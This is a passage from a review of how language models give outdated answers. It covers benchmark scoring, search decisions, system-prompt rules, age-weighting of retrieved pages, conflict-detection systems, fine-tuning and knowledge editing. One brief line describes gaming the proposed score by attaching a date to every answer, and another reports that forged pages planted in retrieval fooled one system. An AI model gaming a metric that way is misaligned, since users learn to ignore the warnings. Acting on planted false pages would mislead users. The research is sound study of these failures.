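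The second requirement is a separate list of superseded answers, each with the dates between which it was correct. TempoMed-Bench comes close, because it lists the old medical advice as a separate option. LiveSearch's daily records could serve the same purpose if researchers compared each wrong answer with the earlier gold answers. The dates would also show how far behind an answer is, which a count of errors would not. If s is the last date on which a stale answer was correct, its lag is t − s. The answer "Keir Starmer" has a lag of three months on 20 October 2026, while "Thomas Tuchel" as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 has a lag of more than five years.

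Scoring should give credit for stating a date and penalize abstention less than a false answer. SimpleQA already records "not attempted" separately from "incorrect", and Wei and colleagues suggest deducting p points for a wrong answer but none for abstaining. FreshQA's strict grading accepts a warning such as "as of my knowledge cutoff" only if the fact clearly hasn't changed. That seems too harsh as a measure of timeliness, since "Starmer was prime minister as of March 2026, but this may have changed" is true and tells the user what to check. But it doesn't fully answer the question, so it should earn less credit than naming the current prime minister.

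Let C be the number of current answers, H the number of superseded answers given with their date, S the number given as if current, and W the number of answers that were never correct. With partial credit h for a dated answer, the score is

(C + hH − p(S + W)) / N,

where N now counts all the questions in the test, including those on which the model abstains. The table applies this to two invented models with 100 questions each, with h = 0.5 and p = 1.

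| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current answer | 70 | 70 |
| Superseded answer, presented as current | 24 | 4 |
| Superseded answer, with its date | 0 | 10 |
| Answer that was never correct | 6 | 6 |
| Abstained | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Stale answers presented as current | 24% | 4% |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.65 |

An ordinary test would rank the models equally, but a user of model A is six times as likely to get an old answer with no warning. Choosing h and p requires judgment, so test designers should publish the counts as well as the score. Otherwise a developer could raise the score by making a model attach a date to every answer, and users would soon learn to ignore the warning.

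The test should also include stable facts, to catch models that hedge or abstain on everything. It should include questions whose dates make no sense, too. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse such questions, as one of five aspects of "temporal awareness", its term. For a retracted finding, there may be no current answer to store. The gold answer would then have to be that the evidence has been withdrawn, and the original finding would go on the list of superseded answers.

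## What keeps answers current, and how well does it work?

Developers can try to prevent stale answers by having the model search before it answers, helping it choose between old and new pages, or retraining it on newer text. If an answer may still be out of date, the model can at least add a warning.

### Deciding whether to search

Searching takes time and costs money, so companies often let the model decide which questions need it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this decision in five commercial models with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were textbook questions, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The others were about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question had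 a "Not enough information to answer" option.

A model should answer the textbook questions from memory and search for the news. Two of the models came close to this:

| Model | Searched on textbook questions | Searched on news questions | News questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% |

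Mistral Small searched on only 39 news questions and answered 38 of them correctly. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and gave a false answer 20 times. Its most common failure was abstaining when it could often have found the answer by searching.

Models searched more often when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest", as more than half did. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of these questions, but on only 77% to 82% of the other news questions. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34% and 2%. The researchers didn't test the same question with and without date words, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, while the word "current" did less than a date to bring out newer names from a model's memory, it may be more useful when search is on.

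Pathirage and Srijomkwan acknowledge many flaws in their study. Their software recorded a search for every answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not one had happened, so they left Gemini out of the comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku often appeared to search and then abstain, sometimes on the grounds that the date was "future" or "fictional", perhaps because the search results never reached the final step. The team meant to tell every model to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. That makes its comparison with Mistral Small unfair, although Grok 4 Fast received the instruction and still searched on 90% of news questions. Some of the gold answers were also wrong, and each model answered each question only once.

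The test also has no questions like "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?", where the model has learned an answer that used to be right. A model has no training data on a price fall after its cutoff, which may lead it to search. But it has learned Starmer's name from thousands of documents, and the question contains no date word, so search rates for such questions could be well below 90%.

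### What developers tell models about cutoffs

Developers can write rules for these cases. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of its website, contains the system prompt dated 9 November, which gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026. As in the older Claude prompt mentioned earlier, Anthropic instructs the model to warn users about outdated information and suggest a web search, so Claude should answer the prime minister question with "Keir Starmer" and a warning. If the user replies that Burnham has taken over, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it without searching. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic adds that the model should admit when it can't verify a name or figure.

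The rule for children's medicines is stricter. If a parent asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give, Claude should search for the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory. An outdated dose can injure a child, so abstaining makes sense even if the remembered dose is probably right.

The Opus 5 prompt also corrects individual facts. For example, Anthropic tells Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because the one run by NEDA, another US organisation, has closed. Many pages in the training data probably still recommend the NEDA helpline. Such corrections cover only the changes that someone at Anthropic notices and considers important enough to add.

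Anthropic's published system prompts don't show when it wants Claude to search. According to the company's *System prompts*, they apply to some chats with web search turned off, and the versions for chats with search on aren't published. A published rule also doesn't show how often the model follows it.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version includes the knowledge cutoff among the facts that a model can usually share with users (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a developer tells the model to use its browsing tool for questions about recent news. A model with only that rule might not search when asked who the prime minister is, since the question isn't obviously about news. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and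 limits".

### Weighting pages by age

After a search, the software can favour newer pages by multiplying each page's relevance score by a weight that shrinks with age:

V = exp(−βΔt),

where Δt is the age of the page and β is how fast that kind of fact goes out of date. If facts change at a constant rate β, then V is the chance that a page is still right. This is the constant-rate formula used earlier for medical reviews, with β = ln 2 / m. Five changes of prime minister in ten years give a β of 0.5 a year, so a page naming the prime minister has a V of exp(−0.5), or 0.61, after one year.

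The weight does little to separate pages of similar age. On 20 October 2026, a news story from 25 June that names Starmer is 117 days old and has a V of 0.85. The government's biography of Burnham, from 20 July, has a V of 0.88. If the software rates the story 4% more relevant to the question, the story ranks first. A higher β would separate them better, but it would also lower the ranking of old pages about facts that never change. The formula scores each page's age separately, so it doesn't account for the biography making the story obsolete, which a reader can see.

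In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such weights can identify unreliable answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 897 questions from news passages and scored each answer by the lowest V among the passages it used. The AUROC was 0.479, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.556 for the model's own confidence.

The system flagged 84 of the model's 341 confident wrong answers, or about 25%. But it flagged 29% of all answers, so it was less likely to flag a confident mistake than an average answer. Syed and colleagues point out that the test supplied only relevant passages, which left little variation in the weights. The method might do better on the open web, where the ages of pages vary more.

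They also used age to choose which five passages the model would read:

| How the software chose passages | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity to the question | 45.0% |
| Preference for the newest | 38.1% |
| Closeness to the date the question is about, with the date supplied | 48.8% |
| Closeness to the date the question is about, with the date found by software | 45.9% |

Favouring the newest passages made the answers worse. Many news questions are about a particular past date, and the newest page may describe a different event. Favouring passages close to the right date helped, but the software could extract a date from only 38% of the questions, so most of the gain disappeared.

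The best value of β also depended on the kind of fact. In hospital records it was 0 for diagnoses and 0.05 for laboratory results, which makes sense because a patient's blood potassium changes much faster than a diagnosis. A general-purpose system would need a suitable β for every kind of question, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that how to set it in a new field is unsolved.

### Looking for evidence of a change

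Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrustRAG*, look for text that explains why two pages disagree. Their system works roughly as follows:

1. A language model extracts facts from the retrieved pages and labels each one as past, current, in transition or of unknown date.
2. For each pair of conflicting facts, it scores how clearly the pages show their order in time (τ) and how clearly they describe an event that connects them (g). The score for a real change is τ × g.
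3. It also scores how suspicious the support for each fact looks, for example when several pages repeat the same story without independent detail.
4. The software accepts the best explanation if it scores at least 0.75 and leads the next by at least 0.25. Otherwise it marks the conflict as unresolved.

If the software finds that a fact has really changed, it keeps both versions and marks the older one as historical when the question is about the present. It sets suspicious facts aside and shows unresolved conflicts to the model that writes the answer.

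In the prime minister example, τ and g would both be high for a page reporting that Burnham succeeded Starmer on 20 July. If the page only called Burnham "the new prime minister", g might be 0.25, and the score for a real change could then be at most 0.25.

The system averaged 81.4% accuracy on four sets of questions with conflicting pages, compared with 80.2% for FaithfulRAG, the next-best system. The table separates questions about the present from those about the past and about the change itself.

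| Method | Current | Historical | Transition | Share of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval | 70.5% | 48.2% | 42.0% | 100% |
| FaithfulRAG | 83.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 89.8% |
| EvoTrustRAG | 82.5% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 82.7% |

EvoTrustRAG's advantage was on questions about the past and about how a fact changed. On questions about the present, which matter most for stale answers, it was slightly behind FaithfulRAG, and it answered fewer questions overall. Both did much better than ordinary retrieval. The models tested had only 7 billion parameters, so the gain could be smaller for a leading model that already compares dates well.

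A forger can also invent a convincing event. When planted pages included a false date or event, the system misclassified 8.6% of the planted claims as real changes, and 16.0% under the strongest attack. It doesn't take into account how reliable a source is, although the earlier calculation about reports of resignations showed that this matters. If every retrieved page repeats the same false claim, the system has nothing to compare it with.

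Software can also make a model rely more on its memory or on its context, but someone still has to decide which to trust. The method in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) runs the model twice and adjusts some of its internal signals on the second run.

### Retraining

Retraining can correct a model's stored knowledge, as a change in Anthropic's prompts illustrates. The system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that the model's answers would otherwise contradict this, because of its knowledge cutoff and what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026.

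But retraining only moves the cutoff later. Claude Opus 5's knowledge of the British prime minister went out of date less than two months after its cutoff. A retrained model can also give an old fact instead of a newer one, for the reasons given earlier.

### Fine-tuning on new guidelines

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples. It costs much less than training a new model, and researchers were already studying it as a way to add new facts in 2024, for example with a test called FineTuneBench. In "Dense Clinical Contrasts", the cancer study introduced earlier, Huang and colleagues examined whether the form of the examples matters. They prepared the training data for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three steps:

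1. Show the model a current recommendation from NCCN, the US cancer network, and ask whether it is correct.
2. If the model rejects it, record the answer the model prefers and have it explain the difference.
3. Have Gemini 3.1 Pro turn this material into questions about patients.

The questions come in four formats: short answer, fill-in-the-blank, select-all-that-apply, and extended matching. In extended matching, several patients share one list of possible answers, so the model has to learn which details make a treatment right for one patient and wrong for another.

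They then tested how well the model determined the stage of a patient's cancer in 1,992 cases. They used a second test, built from clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, to check whether the update had damaged the model's general clinical ability. The table also includes retrieval and knowledge editing.

| Method | Correct cancer stage | General clinical score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
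| Fine-tuning with extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning with the other formats | 61.5% to 62.7% | 0.237 to 0.253 |
| Retrieval (two methods) | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Extended matching did best on both tests. The updated model came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% on staging without any update. Extended matching was also the best format when the team repeated the staging test with Llama 3.1 8B and other sizes of Qwen3.

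It is less clear how much of the gain came from replacing outdated knowledge. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases where the staging rules had changed often, but it also rose by 6.3 points where they had changed less, so the model may have learned to reason better about cancer in general. The training examples don't settle the question, because an answer the model preferred could be an ordinary mistake that had never been official advice. The most direct evidence comes from cases where an earlier staging rule would give a different stage. Accuracy on these rose from 56% to 62%, but they made up only 2.5% of the cases, or about 50, so the gain is about three more correct answers.

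Outdated gold answers can hide a successful update, as in MedGUIDE, an older test. For the most common type of lung cancer, the gold answers to only 43.8% of its questions still matched the latest NCCN guideline. Fine-tuning with extended matching lowered the model's score on the questions about this cancer from 32.7% to 23.2%. This drop could be due to a successful update or to new mistakes.

NCCN revises that lung cancer guideline four to six times a year, so a fine-tuned model could be out of date again within months. Retrieval avoids this problem. Its poor results here may not apply to larger models, which are usually better at using long documents.

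### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing seems suited to a change such as a new prime minister, because it alters one fact without retraining the model, but the results above show that it can also disturb much else. RECIPE improved staging almost as much as the best fine-tuning did, but it lowered the model's general clinical score by 60%. AlphaEdit lowered that score further and hardly improved staging.

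These results come from complicated medical advice, and editing may do less damage when only a name changes. Even then, the ripple effects described earlier would remain, so somebody would still have to check the related facts.

### Telling the user

When a model can't search, it can give the date of its information, warn that the answer may be old, or decline to answer. A date is usually more helpful than a general warning, because a user who has heard about a leadership election after that date has good reason to check.

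A warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Suppose 17 of 100 answers are stale, the rate estimated earlier for medical conclusions after eighteen months. If all 100 carry a warning, a user would have to check all of them to find the 17. If the model warned on only 30 answers, including 15 of the stale ones, half of the user's checks would find a stale answer.

Warnings also annoy users, which gives developers a reason to remove them. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that interrupts a conversation. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to keep caveats brief and mention its cutoff only when relevant. Having fewer warnings could make the remaining ones more noticeable, provided the models keep the important ones.

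Models can abstain fairly selectively when offered the option. With search off, the five models in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test abstained on 43% to 77% of the news questions and at most 0.5% of the textbook questions. But the test questions offered that option explicitly, which users' questions seldom do. As with the decision to search, the test doesn't show whether a model would abstain when it has learned an answer that is now out of date.

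None of these studies measured whether readers act on a date or a warning. Only 4% of users in the survey regularly clicked through to the original sources, which suggests that many would not check, though the survey had no questions about warnings. Researchers could test this by giving some readers an answer with its date and others the same answer without it, then recording how many in each group look for something newer.

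### Which failure each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the web | The fact changed after the training cutoff | The model doesn't search, or finds old or false pages |
| Adding a date to the question | The model knows the newer fact but prefers the older one | The change came after the cutoff |
| Adding facts to the system prompt | A few important facts have changed since the cutoff | Nobody has added the fact in question |
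| Weighting pages by age | Much older pages rank above newer ones | The newest page is false or about something else |
| Labelling evidence as past, current or in transition | The model can't tell an update from a contradiction | The pages don't describe the change, or a forger has invented one |
| Retraining | Many facts changed between the old cutoff and the new one | Facts change after the new cutoff, and old text remains in the data |
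| Fine-tuning | A known set of facts or guidelines has changed | The guidelines change again |
| Editing the weights | One known fact is wrong | Related facts stay old, and other abilities may suffer |
| Giving a date or a warning | The user takes an old answer for a current one | The answer is still old, and the user may ignore the warning |
| Abstaining | The model would otherwise give an unreliable answer | The user gets no answer, even if the model knew the right one |
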